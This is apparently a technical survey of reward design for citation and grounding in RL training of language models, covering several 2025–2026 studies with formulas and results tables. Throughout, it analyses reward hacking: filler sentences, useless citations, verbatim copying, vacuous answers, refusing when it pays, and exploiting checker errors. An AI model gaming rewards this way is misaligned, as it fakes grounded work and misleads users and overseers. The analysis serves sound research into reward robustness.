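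This score also does not detect a useless citation among useful ones. The judge reads all the snippets for a claim together, so the bridge sentence with its citation to the paint passage would get an F1 of 1. ALCE's precision rule penalises that citation. Under the *DR Tulu* formula, a policy can attach extra sources to a claim without directly lowering its reward. If the policy has invented another identifier, adding valid ones raises the share of identifiers that are valid.

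### What changed during training

The citation reward in *DR Tulu* supplements a main reward based on rubrics, which are lists of question-specific criteria that an LLM judge applies to the report. The developers used the citation reward for the first 650 steps, then switched it off because it had levelled out and its judge calls made training much slower. They switched it on again from step 3,350 to step 4,000 because citation quality had dropped.

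The table shows citation quality on ScholarQA-CS2, a set of questions about scientific literature. The middle two rows come from the evaluation in *DEEPRUBRIC*, which may differ slightly from the evaluation used for the other rows.

| Checkpoint | Citation precision | Citation recall |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 65.3 | 51.6 |
| Step 1,000 | 90.6 | 76.1 |
| Step 1,900 | 88.6 | 73.7 |
| Step 4,000 | 90.5 | 71.6 |

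Most of the improvement came early, when the reward was often active. The benchmark uses a different judge from the one in training, so the policy didn't just learn to score well with the training judge. However, no run omitted the citation reward from the start, and the rubrics may also have improved the citations.

The run was split into two branches at step 650, and both ended at step 1,300. The average over four benchmarks was 60.6 with the citation reward and 61.2 without it. On ScholarQA-CS2, where citation precision and recall make up half of the score, the results were 86.4 and 86.7. Both branches had already trained with the reward for 650 steps, so the comparison shows only that another 650 steps with it did not improve these scores. The later drop in citation quality suggests that the model can lose the habit of citing well without the reward, in which case reintroducing the reward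 occasionally may be enough.

### Terms for length, spread and number

*DEEPRUBRIC* (June 2026) keeps the per-claim F1 and the weights of 0.6 and 0.4, and gives the citation reward a weight of 0.2 in the total. It replaces the share of valid identifiers with

v × m × (0.7 + 0.1d + 0.2n)

where v is the share of valid identifiers and m is the share of cited claims that are more than a scrap of text (at least four words or similar units, and 18 characters). The score d, from 0 to 1, measures how widely and evenly the citations are spread through the report. The score n is the number of distinct valid sources divided by six, up to a maximum of 1.

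The term m stops a policy from attaching citations to single words or symbols. The other added terms slightly lower the reward for citing very little. A report with one perfect citation has n = 1/6 and a low d, so it earns about 0.9 where the *DR Tulu* formula could give 1.0. This score has a weight of 0.2, so the total reward differs by only about 0.02. Any six valid sources earn the full n, even if they don't support any of the claims.

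Over 140 training steps, citation precision on ScholarQA-CS2 rose from 83.9 to 91.5 and recall from 61.4 to 72.2. The rubric ablations kept the citation reward unchanged, so they don't show how much of this improvement that reward caused.

### Filler, contradictions and copying

Both formulas give full marks to a sentence that needs no citation. The table applies the *DR Tulu* version to reports with ten claims each.

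| Report | Mean F1 | Valid share | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| One supported citation, nine sentences that need none | 1 | 1 | 1.0 |
| Ten cited claims, eight with full and two with partial support | 0.933 | 1 | 0.96 |
| Ten sentences that need no citation | 1 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Ten cited claims, three with full support and seven with none | 0.3 | 1 | 0.58 |
| Ten cited claims, none with support | 0 | 1 | 0.4 |

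A report that makes no factual claims earns a higher reward than any fully cited report whose mean F1 is below 1/3. Filler also reduces the penalty for errors. Adding five sentences that need no citation to the five-claim report in the earlier example raises its mean F1 from 0.533 to 0.767 and its reward from 0.72 to 0.86.

ALCE has the opposite problem. It requires a citation for every sentence, so "I'm happy to help" lowers recall. One compromise is to average F1 over only the claims that have or need a citation. The five-claim report would then score 0.65 with or without the filler. A report with one good citation and nothing else of substance would still score 1.0, so the total reward must also measure content. The rubric measures content in both designs, with a weight of 0.5 in *DEEPRUBRIC*.

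Separating filler from factual claims also takes judgement. The prompt in *DEEPRUBRIC* exempts introductions, transitions, restatements of the question and summaries that follow cited claims. A policy could put an unsupported conclusion in a sentence that looks like a summary, and the judge would have to detect that the conclusion is new.

The same prompt counts a claim as partially supported if more than half of it has support, even if a small portion is absent from the snippet or contradicts it. Suppose a snippet states that a drug reduced deaths by 12% in a trial of 400 patients, but the report gives the figure as 21%. If the judge treats the number as a small portion of the claim, the sentence gets 0.5 for support and an F1 of 0.667. A safer rule would give 0 for any contradiction and keep 0.5 for claims that go a little beyond the source.

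For full support, the prompt requires most of the information to come from the snippet and describes the matching parts as "almost identical", which favours copying. If the judge reads that phrase literally, a verbatim sentence gets an F1 of 1 while an accurate paraphrase gets 0.667, so GRPO makes the copy more likely whenever the two appear in the same group and are otherwise equal. This most disadvantages claims that combine two sources, because no single snippet closely resembles them. Replacing the phrase with the definition of entailment would remove the explicit preference for matching words, although a checker may still accept copied text more readily.

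Gao and colleagues tested answers that simply copied the top retrieved passage and cited it. These answers got almost perfect citation scores, but they scored poorly on ALCE's separate fluency measure because the text was unnaturally long. Answers that copied only the passage's first two sentences were fluent enough but covered too few of the expected facts.

### Adding a reward for the correct answer

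A support check can't tell whether a well-supported answer is the right one. Tamo, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *EvidenceRL*, trained models with GRPO to diagnose heart conditions from hospital records and to answer bar-exam questions, with the reward

format + correctness + 2 × (g + 1) / 2

where format is 1 for valid output, correctness runs from 0 to 1, and g is a grounding score from −1 to 1. To compute g, an entailment checker with fixed weights compares the model's reasoning with one piece of evidence at a time, such as a scan report or a retrieved document. Each comparison gives the probability of entailment minus the probability of contradiction. The score g is the result furthest from zero, with its sign.

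Separate comparisons keep a long record from obscuring the one section that matters, but g can change abruptly because it takes the result with the largest absolute value. With results of +0.6 and −0.5, g is +0.6 and the grounding term adds 1.6. If the −0.5 becomes −0.7, g is −0.7 and the term adds only 0.3. The comparisons also don't cover citations, so a model could cite the wrong document without losing any reward. The reward measures consistency with the evidence, and a designer who wants correct citations would have to run the same comparison on each cited passage.

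With these weights, a correct answer with neutral evidence (g = 0) earns 3, the same as a wrong answer with full support. This may help explain why adding the grounding reward reduced accuracy somewhat on the heart diagnoses. In the table, F1 measures the agreement between the model's top three diagnoses and the recorded ones, and grounding is the average result over all pieces of evidence. Both are multiplied by 100.

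| Model | F1, untrained | F1, format and correctness | F1, full reward | Grounding, untrained | Grounding, format and correctness | Grounding, full reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 37.0 | 57.5 | 54.5 | 45.3 | 56.4 | 77.0 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 44.2 | 49.7 | 46.8 | 34.3 | 39.4 | 54.0 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 46.5 | 54.2 | 49.3 | 21.5 | 25.8 | 38.0 |

Rewarding correctness alone improved grounding a little, and the full reward improved it much more. The full reward also lowered accuracy by 3 to 5 points, a loss that Tamo and colleagues call minor but that, for the two Gemma models, is more than half of the gain from the correctness reward.

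They also used a different algorithm to train models on pairs of answers chosen only for their grounding. With Llama-3.2-3B, average grounding rose to 62.4, but F1 reached only 38.7, barely above the untrained model. Imitation training was worse for grounding, which fell from 37.1 to 1.2 for Gemma-3-27B. Imitation training had improved citations considerably in *GenProve*, so its effect probably depends on how carefully the examples connect claims with evidence.

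On the bar-exam questions, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy rose from 57.3% to 60.7%, well within the margin of error of about 9 points. Among correct answers, the share with clear support rose from 32.8% to 67.6%. Lucky guesses, meaning correct answers whose reasoning contradicts the evidence, fell from 12.8% to 4.3% of all answers.

### How often the checker is wrong

A support check counts as a verifiable reward. An entailment checker with fixed weights gives the same result every time for the same input, but its accuracy still has to be measured.

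In 2023, Gao and colleagues found that TRUE agreed with human labels on 85.1% of judgements about citation recall and 77.6% about citation precision. Agreement was lower on precision partly because the annotators accepted citations that gave partial support, which TRUE cannot detect.

More recent figures come from related tasks. Jeong's two judges differed by about five points on the share of unsupported citations, so at least one was inaccurate. *DEEPRUBRIC* tested its rubrics by replacing three to five facts in each of 750 reports with plausible errors. The judge failed to score the original above the corrupted copy in 99 cases (13.2%) when another model had written the rubric from the question and a search, and in 46 cases (6.1%) when the rubric came from a prepared collection of evidence. Better evidence can therefore halve a judge's errors. A single wrong fact in one cited sentence is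 probably harder to catch than several in one report.

Random checker errors mostly slow training down. Suppose a checker judges each sentence correctly 85% of the time, with independent errors. One ten-sentence answer has eight supported sentences and another has six. Their expected scores are 0.71 and 0.57, so the gap shrinks from 0.20 to 0.14. The worse answer scores higher 11% of the time and ties 16% of the time. Over thousands of groups, the policy still learns to prefer the better answer.

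Systematic errors are more dangerous because training reinforces answers that exploit them. Gao and colleagues made an early measurement of this in ALCE. They had ChatGPT write four answers to each question, kept the one with the highest automatic citation recall, and compared the gain measured by the checker with the gain measured by human judges.

| Questions | Gain in recall, checker | Gain in recall, people |
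|---|---|---|
| ASQA | 8.6 | 4.6 |
| ELI5 | 10.2 | 8.9 |

Human evaluators confirmed about half of the gain on ASQA and most of the gain on ELI5. Choosing the best of four answers optimizes only slightly for the checker's score, far less than a long training run does.

Scoring outputs with a second checker is a cheaper way than human labelling to look for signs of overfitting to the training checker. When Tamo and colleagues rescored their models' heart diagnoses with a checker that had played no part in training, the share of predictions that were both correct and well supported still rose for all five models. The gains ranged from 1.0 to 16.0 points, compared with 5.3 to 29.8 points under the training checker. They attribute the smaller gains to the second checker's lack of medical training, but overfitting to the training checker would have the same effect, and only human labels could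 separate the two explanations. Some of the remaining gain also comes from more accurate diagnoses, which raise this measure with either checker.

Better checking takes more model calls. ALCE's rules need up to seven calls for a sentence with three citations. One call checks all the passages together, three check the passages individually, and three check the pairs left when each passage is removed. The *DR Tulu* reward needs two calls per cited claim. The final model averages about 36 citations per report on ScholarQA-CS2, and each training step scores 256 reports. If the training reports have as many citations, and each belongs to a separate claim, the reward needs roughly 18,000 calls per step, not counting those for uncited sentences.

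A smaller judge may be good enough. *DR Tulu* replaced the GPT models that wrote and applied the rubrics and scored the citations with Qwen3-8B, the model from which the policy started. After 1,000 steps, the average benchmark score was 58.3, compared with 59.6 with the GPT models and 53.9 before reinforcement learning. That average covers much more than citations, so it doesn't show that the smaller judge detects unsupported claims equally well. Scoring a random sample of each report's claims would reduce the number of judge calls and leave the expected F1 unchanged, but it would make each reward noisier.

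## Combining the parts into one reward

GRPO needs a single number for each rollout, so a designer who scores format, source existence, citations and the answer separately has to combine the scores. The table lists four common methods, and many rewards use more than one.

| Method | What the policy can trade off | When it gives no signal |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum: multiply each part by a weight and add | Any part for any other, at a rate set by the weights | When all totals in a group are equal, even if the parts differ |
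| Gate: pay a part only if a check passes | Nothing in the gated part makes up for failing the check | For the gated part, when every rollout fails the check |
| Product: multiply the citation score by answer correctness | No citation score makes up for a wrong answer | For citations, when every answer is wrong |
| Stages: change the reward during training | Behaviour that the current stage doesn't score can get worse at no cost | For any behaviour that the current stage doesn't score |

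Suppose correctness is 0 or 1 and citation F1 has the same weight. If the reward is their sum, a correct answer with useless citations gets 1, and so does a wrong answer with perfect citations. If a group contains only these two kinds of rollout, every advantage is zero. If the reward is their product, both kinds get 0, the same as a wrong answer with useless citations. A common compromise is to reward correctness and add the product as a bonus. A correct answer then gets 1 with useless citations and 2 with perfect ones, while a wrong answer gets 0.

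### A gated sum for Thai law

The Thai legal reward is a sum with two gates. In the July 2025 preprint, which the four-rollout example followed, a rollout that fails a check loses the later parts of the reward but keeps what it has already earned. The published version, *Aligning LLMs for Thai Legal Question Answering with Efficient Semantic-Similarity Rewards* (Akarajaradwong, Chaksangchaichot and colleagues, 2025), is stricter, and gives a rollout zero in total if its format is wrong or if it cites even one law section that was not in the prompt. It also makes clear that the existence part is a flat 0.5, with no partial credit.

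In that example, rollout C cited [9] when the prompt had only five statutes. Under the stricter rule, its reward falls from 1.0 to 0 and its advantage drops from −0.40 to −0.99, the same as for rollout D, which is missing a tag. The advantage of rollout B, which cited every statute, rises from +0.70 to +0.81. The flat 0.5 doesn't help the policy choose between supplied sources, because every rollout that passes receives it.

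Akarajaradwong and colleagues also added a reward for answer quality, in two versions. The first uses an embedding model, which turns texts into vectors, to score the answer's similarity to a reference answer from 0 to 1. The second uses a 72-billion-parameter LLM judge, which gives 0, 0.5 or 1 for covering the reference answer and another 1 for not contradicting it. Training took 104 GPU-hours with the similarity reward and 264 with the judge.

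They trained three 7-billion-parameter models: Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Typhoon2 and OpenThaiGPT1.5. The last two are versions of Qwen2.5 with further pretraining on Thai text. The training questions came from 35 Thai financial laws, and each prompt included up to ten sections, a mix of the gold sections and others picked by a retriever. The in-domain test uses similar questions, most with one gold section. The out-of-domain test uses real tax rulings, which often rely on several sections. The table gives citation F1.

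| Test | Model | Untrained | Imitation | GRPO, similarity | GRPO, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-domain | Qwen2.5 | 0.410 | 0.569 | 0.715 | 0.680 |
| In-domain | Typhoon2 | 0.360 | 0.574 | 0.683 | 0.651 |
| In-domain | OpenThaiGPT1.5 | 0.430 | 0.561 | 0.702 | 0.720 |
| Tax rulings | Qwen2.5 | 0.211 | 0.098 | 0.156 | 0.168 |
| Tax rulings | Typhoon2 | 0.127 | 0.107 | 0.211 | 0.204 |
| Tax rulings | OpenThaiGPT1.5 | 0.185 | 0.104 | 0.248 | 0.209 |

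The abstract claims gains in citation F1 of up to 90%. That is Typhoon2's gain after GRPO over the same model before any training on the task, when it had the lowest in-domain score of the three models. The gain over imitation training on the same data is 19%. The abstract also claims a 31% gain over imitation in the joint score, which averages citation F1, coverage and consistency with the reference answer. In the results, however, 31% is the gain over the untrained model, and the gain over imitation is about 14%.

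GRPO still beat imitation in all twelve comparisons. But on the tax rulings, it raised citation F1 only for the two models with extra Thai pretraining, and Qwen2.5 ended below its starting point. A model can't cite a section the retriever didn't return, which capped F1 at 0.922 in-domain and 0.481 on the tax rulings.

To see what the answer reward contributed, Akarajaradwong and colleagues trained OpenThaiGPT1.5 with neither version and with both. These are the in-domain results:

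| Answer reward | Citation F1 | Coverage | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 0.430 | 0.556 | 0.823 |
| None | 0.670 | 0.548 | 0.804 |
| Similarity | 0.702 | 0.721 | 0.855 |
| Judge | 0.720 | 0.668 | 0.871 |
| Both, added together | 0.691 | 0.611 | 0.853 |

Training with citation rewards alone made the model's citations much better but its answers slightly worse. Adding an answer reward improved the answers and also raised citation F1 by 3 to 5 points. Each row comes from a single training run, so small differences may be due to chance.

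The similarity reward worked less well on the tax rulings, where similarity to the reference answer no longer tracked coverage. In one case, the question was whether a state agency had to pay stamp duty on a funding agreement. The model trained with the judge first classified the agreement as a contract for work, which makes it taxable. The model trained on similarity skipped that step and wrongly concluded that the agency was exempt.

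Output order also mattered. In-domain citation F1 fell from 0.702 to 0.655 when Akarajaradwong and colleagues had the same model list its citations before the answer instead of after it.

### Why the weights can mislead

Using both answer rewards gave worse coverage than using either one alone. Akarajaradwong and colleagues suspect that the parts interfered with each other or were badly scaled. Scaling matters in GRPO because the weights in a sum don't determine how much each part counts. If rollout i scores r_ik on part k, and that part has weight w_k, then

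A_i = Σ_k w_k (r_ik − μ_k) / σ

where μ_k is the group's mean on part k and σ is the standard deviation of the totals. The influence of a part depends on its weight multiplied by how much it varies within the group. A part that hardly varies has little effect, even if its weight is large.

Suppose format and citation F1 both have a weight of 1 and vary independently. If half the rollouts fail the format check, giving format a standard deviation of 0.5, and F1 has a standard deviation of 0.1, then format accounts for 96% of the variance in the total reward (0.25 out of 0.26). Once every rollout passes the check, all of the variance comes from F1, so the focus of training shifts from format to F1 even though the weights haven't changed.

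A part with high variance can also reinforce bad behaviour in another part. In this group, the answer score is 0 or 1 and F1 varies much less:

| Rollout | Answer | Citation F1 | Total | Advantage | Advantage if each part is standardised first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.4 | 1.4 | +0.73 | −0.41 |
| B | 1 | 0.6 | 1.6 | +1.21 | +1.00 |
| C | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | −0.73 | +0.41 |
| D | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | −1.21 | −1.00 |

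With the ordinary sum, training makes A's citations more likely and C's less likely, although A's are the worst in the group and C's are the best. The last column shows the result of standardising each part separately, by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, before adding them. Both parts now have equal influence, but training reinforces C, which has the wrong answer, and discourages A, which has the right one. Standardising also makes a trivial spread in F1, such as 0.60 to 0.61, count as much as a large one.

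A designer who cares more about correct answers may prefer the ordinary sum. Either way, the designer can log the standard deviation of each part within groups to see which part is influencing training most at each point.

Variance alone does not explain the Thai result. The judge's scores move in steps of 0.5 or 1, so they probably vary more than the similarity score. But if the judge's scores had dominated the sum, coverage should have been close to the 0.668 it reached with the judge alone, and it was 0.611.

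### Paying for evidence when the answer is correct

Chen, Shieh and Bing (2026), in *LongRLVR*, trained models to answer questions about long documents split into numbered chunks. The model lists the chunks it needs and then answers. The reward is

R = a + 0.1F + 0.9aF

where a is the reward for the answer and F is the F-beta score of the listed chunks against the gold ones. A small part of F is unconditional, and the rest depends on the answer.

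The unconditional part addresses a weakness of rewarding answers alone. If a question needs several chunks, choosing one of them raises the chance of a correct answer only when the model has also chosen the others. Chen and colleagues proved that the learning signal for each chunk is at most proportional to the probability that the model has chosen all the others. If a question needs four chunks and the policy picks each independently 10% of the time, then for any one chunk, the other three are all present in only one rollout in a thousand, so the policy almost never learns that the chunk was useful. A reward for each gold chunk gives a signal that doesn't depend on the others. The proof covers a simpler reward that adds up points for gold chunks, not the F-beta score used in training.

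When the reward depended only on the answer, the share of gold chunks that the model found soon stopped rising. With F as the whole reward, the model was good at finding the gold chunks, but its accuracy on LongBench v2 rose and then fell. The full reward avoided both problems. For Qwen2.5-14B-1M, accuracy was 40.2% before training, 39.8% with the answer reward alone and 46.5% with the full reward. The weight of 0.1 worked better than either 0, which makes all of F conditional, or 1, which makes all of it unconditional.

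Chen and colleagues set β to 2, which favours recall, because a missing chunk can make the question impossible to answer. That makes sense for chunks that only the model will use, but it would be risky for citations meant for a reader. In the earlier example with one gold source among five, a policy that cites all five would score 0.556, while one that cites a single source at random would average 0.2.

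#### Citation-aware rubric rewards

Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining the Evidence*, pay for citations only if the answer is correct. Their search agents answer questions that hide several entities behind descriptions. A question might ask where the director of a film was born, and identify the film only by its prize and year. Before training, an LLM splits each question into simple statements, called rubrics, such as "this person directed this film". An LLM judge then scores the agent's final response in three steps:

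1. It checks whether the response names the hidden entities in each rubric.
2. It checks whether the cited web pages, taken together, fully support the rubric with those names filled in.
3. A program keeps only the supported rubrics that connect to the final answer through shared entities.

The rubric score is the share of rubrics that pass all three steps. The connection step stops the agent from getting points for true statements about unrelated people or films. At most the first 20 cited pages count, so the agent can't raise its score by citing a huge number of pages. Because the judge pools the cited pages, the score doesn't depend on whether each link is next to the claim it supports.

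C-GRPO, their version of GRPO, uses the reward

R = 0.7a + 0.3aS

where a is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and S is the rubric score divided by the highest rubric score in the group. A rollout with a format error, or one that exceeds the limits on length or tool calls, gets 0.

The table gives the accuracy of a 30-billion-parameter agent on BrowseComp, a set of questions whose answers are hard to find on the web. Training used a context limit of 64,000 tokens.

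| Training | 64,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 12.2 | 20.5 |
| Plus GRPO, answer reward only | 16.0 | 18.9 |
| Plus C-GRPO | 17.9 | 24.8 |

With the answer reward alone, the agent improved at the length used in training but got worse at longer lengths. Zhang and colleagues found that it had learned to guess from the last few clues in a question without checking the rest. C-GRPO removed much of the incentive for this shortcut, because an unchecked clue lowers the rubric score. On BrowseComp questions that all the agents solved, the C-GRPO agent cited an average of 4.3 pages and satisfied 5.2 of about 10 rubrics, while the agent trained with only the answer reward cited 3.5 pages and satisfied 4.0 rubrics. The C-GRPO agent was therefore not padding its answers with citations up to the 20-page cap.

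For a smaller agent with 4 billion parameters, BrowseComp accuracy at 128,000 tokens was 14.7 with no rubric reward, 13.0 with a weight of 0.1, 17.5 with 0.3 and 17.0 with 0.5. The dip at 0.1 suggests that a few points of difference can be noise, although 0.3 was also the best weight on the other three benchmarks. Removing the connection step lowered BrowseComp accuracy from 17.5 to 15.1. The project's repository, THUDM's *Chaining the Evidence* (2026), contains the reward, training and evaluation code. The team released the trained models and the training questions with their rubrics on Hugging Face, a model-sharing platform.

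#### Should a wrong answer earn anything for its evidence?

The two designs differ in what they pay for good evidence behind a wrong answer:

| Rollout | LongRLVR | C-GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer, full evidence score | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Correct answer, no evidence score | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| Wrong answer, full evidence score | 0.1 | 0 |
| Wrong answer, no evidence score | 0 | 0 |

GRPO's normalization cancels the 0.1 weight when every answer in a group is wrong. If four such rollouts have F-beta scores of 0.8, 0.4, 0.4 and 0, their rewards are 0.08, 0.04, 0.04 and 0. The advantages are +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41, the same as with a weight of 1. The small weight matters only in groups that contain both right and wrong answers, where it keeps correctness the main influence on the advantages. C-GRPO provides no training signal when every answer is wrong. When every answer is correct, both designs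 can still teach the model to choose better evidence, but a reward for correctness alone cannot.

Zhang and colleagues also tried giving the rubric reward to wrong answers. The 4-billion-parameter agent's accuracy on BrowseComp fell from 17.5 to 13.3, below the 14.1 it had before reinforcement learning. They attribute the drop to groups with few correct answers or many over-length rollouts, in which a wrong answer can get a positive advantage. For example, if two rollouts in a group of four exceed the length limit and the other two give wrong answers with rubric scores of 0.8 and 0.2, the wrong answer that scored 0.8 gets an advantage of +1.68, so training makes it more likely.

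This seems to contradict the results of Chen and colleagues, who found that rewarding the evidence behind wrong answers helped. One likely explanation is that their evidence score uses gold labels, so a rollout gets credit only for finding the right chunks. The rubric score doesn't compare the hidden entities with the correct ones, so an agent can get partial credit for documenting the wrong person. Zhang and colleagues also tested another method, which rewards wrong answers for naming the correct hidden entities. At 128,000 tokens, the smaller agent did better with that method than with the answer reward alone on three of four benchmarks. It therefore seems safer to reward the evidence behind a wrong answer when gold labels confirm that it is the right evidence.

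### Training in stages and learning to refuse

Sim and colleagues combine all four methods. Their format check is a gate, so a rollout that fails it keeps only its tag-count score. A statement that contains an expected answer earns 0.5. It earns another 0.5 if an entailment checker finds its citations correct, and loses 0.5 if the checker finds them wrong. Statements without an expected answer earn nothing, whatever they cite.

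A correct statement is therefore worth 1 with good citations and 0 with bad ones. If the chance of good citations is q, its expected value is

0.5 + 0.5q − 0.5(1 − q) = q

so even a doubtful citation never makes a correct statement worth less than leaving it out. The reward also ignores the citations of incorrect statements, so it can't discourage false claims that cite a source.

The first stage trains on 300 questions that the supplied documents can answer. The second stage uses 3,000 questions, half of them unanswerable, and adds a refusal reward:

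- If the question is answerable, the model gets 0.5 for not refusing and 0 for refusing.
- If it is unanswerable, the model gets a score close to 1 for a refusal that closely matches a reference refusal, and 0 for anything else.

#### When refusing pays

Let p be the probability that the question is answerable, and v the reward that an answer would then earn for its statements and citations. Answering has an expected reward of p(0.5 + v), and refusing has one of about 1 − p. Answering pays more if

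p > 1 / (1.5 + v)

| Expected reward for statements, v | Answering pays if p exceeds |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 |
| 1 (one correct, well-cited statement) | 0.40 |
| 3 (three such statements) | 0.22 |

The last row assumes that rewards add up over statements. A weak model, whose answers earn little reward on average, should refuse unless the documents are fairly certain to contain an answer. A strong model should answer even when the documents probably don't contain one, especially if the question calls for a list. Half of the second-stage questions are answerable, so a model that can't distinguish them from the rest earns more by refusing every question if its v is below 0.5.

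Some models instead refused less after training. The instruction-tuned LLaMA-3.1-8B answered 1% to 4% of questions on the three main test sets before training and 100% afterwards, although its answers were often poor. The first stage probably caused this, because it never rewards a refusal. Once no rollout refuses, the refusal reward is the same for every rollout in a group, so it can't bring refusals back.

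The penalty for bad citations also affects refusals. Without it, a correct statement is worth 0.5 + 0.5q instead of q, which raises the reward for answering. For an answer with three correct statements, one well cited, v rises from 1 to 2 and the threshold falls from 0.40 to 0.29. When Sim and colleagues removed the penalty, Qwen3-8B answered nearly every question. On QAMPARI, where about 70% of questions are unanswerable, its refusal F1 fell from 67.96 to 22.78. The penalty seemed to matter less for Qwen3-4B, but the instruction-tuned version of that model already answered more than 98% of questions with the penalty in place.

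#### What the stages achieved

Sim and colleagues measure overall quality with Trust-Score, the average of the F1 scores for correct answers, refusals and citations. Training raised it by an average of 11.5 points for reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer, and by 7.0 points for instruction-tuned models. Two-stage training scored higher than the second stage alone in seven of nine comparisons. The table gives Trust-Scores for the reasoning models on ExpertQA, a set of questions unlike those used in training.

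| Model | Untrained | Stage 1 only | Stage 2 only | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 40.7 | 39.0 | 43.2 | 46.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.2 | 37.8 | 44.5 | 52.6 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 27.7 | 28.9 | 30.6 | 47.1 |

Most of the benefit of adding the first stage came from better refusals. LLaMA-3.1-8B scored 16.5 points higher with both stages than with the second alone. Better refusals contributed 12.3 of those points and better citations 2.2. For Qwen3-4B, citation F1 was the same with or without the first stage.

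Surprisingly, a first stage with no reward for refusing leads to better refusals later. Sim and colleagues suggest that learning everything at once makes the reward noisy. More specifically, once the model has learned the format in the first stage, more of the remaining differences in reward within a group may come from the decision to answer or refuse. Logging the variance of each part of the reward would test this, and would help explain why the reasoning models learned to refuse after the first stage but the instruction-tuned LLaMA did not.

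Several models got worse on at least one measure. On ASQA, the instruction-tuned Qwen3-4B's score for correct answers fell from 62.50 to 51.25 and its Trust-Score fell from 58.19 to 55.53, while its citation F1 rose from about 69.5 to 74.9. A summed reward permits this because a gain in one part can offset a loss in another.

GRPO also harmed some models that had already been trained to imitate GPT-4's answers. For Qwen3-8B on QAMPARI, where each answer is a list, the score for correct answers fell from 56.61 to 44.00. Sim and colleagues suggest that the strict reward made the model list only the one or two answers it was sure of. But if rewards add up over statements, a wrong statement doesn't lower the total, so the formula doesn't encourage such caution. Their other explanation, that small changes in wording kept answers from exactly matching the expected ones, fits the formula better.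 On ELI5, which needs long explanations, GRPO improved most models trained this way.

### Switching parts off when they stop helping

*DR Tulu* switched its citation reward off and on by hand. Hu and colleagues automated this kind of decision in their work on Chinese law. Their paper proposes signal balancing and reward scheduling, but only the scheduling concerns rewards.

Signal balancing applies to the imitation stage, where the model learns to copy a reasoning trace followed by an answer. The traces are about four times as long as the answers, so averaging the loss over all tokens gives the answer about a fifth of the weight. Hu and colleagues averaged the loss separately over the trace and the answer, then weighted the two averages equally. The average score on their main legal benchmark rose from 0.7399 to 0.7667.

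Separate averaging balances the two parts in every example, however long the trace is. Counting each answer token four times gives them about equal weight on average, but it raised the score only to 0.7428, so the gain doesn't come simply from giving answers more weight overall. The exact balance mattered little, since giving the trace 25% or 75% of the weight still scored above 0.76.

After the imitation stage, reward scheduling keeps the main task rewards on throughout and uses six auxiliary rewards one at a time. These cover the output tags, the data format, the citation format, the writing style, whether cited statutes are authentic, and whether those statutes support the conclusion. At regular intervals, the program tests the model on a separate development set. If the best score hasn't improved enough over four intervals, the program drops the current auxiliary reward, restores the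 best saved version of the model and switches on the next reward. The last phase uses only the main rewards.

| Training after imitation | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.7667 |
| GRPO, main and all auxiliary rewards summed | 0.7671 |
| GRPO, main rewards only | 0.7684 |
| Scheduled rewards, without restoring the best version | 0.7718 |
| Scheduled rewards, restoring the best version | 0.7786 |

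Adding all six auxiliary rewards to the sum was no better than leaving them out. This agrees with the Thai result that more parts don't necessarily make a better reward, although a difference of 0.0013 could easily be noise.

Scheduling did better, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the schedule. The full method beat the main rewards alone by 0.0102, and 0.0068 of that came from restoring the best checkpoint. The fixed-reward runs didn't include this step and might also have improved with it. In a separate test that skipped the imitation stage, changing only the order of the auxiliary rewards moved the score by up to 0.0064.

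The case for scheduling is stronger for the authenticity check. When the check stayed on throughout, it led the model to repeat real statutes. Scheduling curbed the repetition, and the model scored slightly higher for applying the right statutes (0.681 compared with 0.669). The development score excludes the auxiliary rewards, so a policy can't keep one switched on merely by exploiting it.

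## Answers that score well by copying, saying little or declining

A policy can raise its score on a support check without getting better at supporting what it writes. It can copy sentences from the sources, write sentences that say too little to be wrong, write less, or decline to answer. *Copying Is Not Grounding* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026) measures all four. The answers in that study contain no citation markers, so an entailment checker compares each sentence with all the supplied passages. Citation rewards have the same weakness, because a policy that copies a sentence from passage [2] only has to cite [2] to pass.

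### Why a support reward pays for copying

The reward R in these experiments is the share of an answer's sentences that the checker accepts. Pham and colleagues measure copying by a text's copy share, the fraction of its words that lie in verbatim matches of at least five words with the passages. A sentence counts as copied if its copy share is 0.5 or more, and as authored otherwise.

Let ρ be the share of an answer's sentences that are copied. Let s_c be the share of copied sentences that the checker accepts, and s_a the share of authored sentences that it accepts. Then

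R = ρ × s_c + (1 − ρ) × s_a = s_a + ρ × (s_c − s_a)

If the checker accepts copied sentences more often than sentences the policy writes itself, the policy can raise R by copying more and writing less, without making its own sentences any more reliable.

When Qwen3.5-9B answered ASQA questions before training, the checker rejected 15.3% of its authored sentences and 4.2% of its copied ones. At those rates, an answer scores 0.847 on average if all its sentences are authored, 0.903 if half are copied, and 0.958 if all are copied. These differences are large enough for GRPO to reinforce copying. Pham and colleagues found that, among answers to the same question, those that copied more earned more reward, for all four models and on every data set they sampled.

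The checker's higher scores for copied text are largely justified. In RAGTruth, a collection of model answers with human labels, annotators found errors in 12.2% of the sentences that models wrote themselves and 1.9% of those they copied. But a copied sentence's reliability comes from the source, so accepting it gives no evidence that the model can support its own statements.

### What the policy learned instead

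Pham and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B to raise R on 3,689 questions from ASQA and RAGTruth. The table gives results on ASQA test questions, with all columns except words in percentages. A sentence is vacuous if the checker accepts it given only the question. Exact match is the share of expected short answers that appear in the response.

| Training | Reward | Exact match | Words | Copy share | Refusals | Vacuous |
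|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1 | 45.5 | 73.5 | 38.8 | 6.1 | 21.5 |
| GRPO | 98.9 | 27.6 | 13.7 | 72.8 | 0.0 | 18.1 |
| GRPO with a KL penalty | 92.3 | 41.8 | 60.0 | 39.2 | 14.7 | 28.5 |
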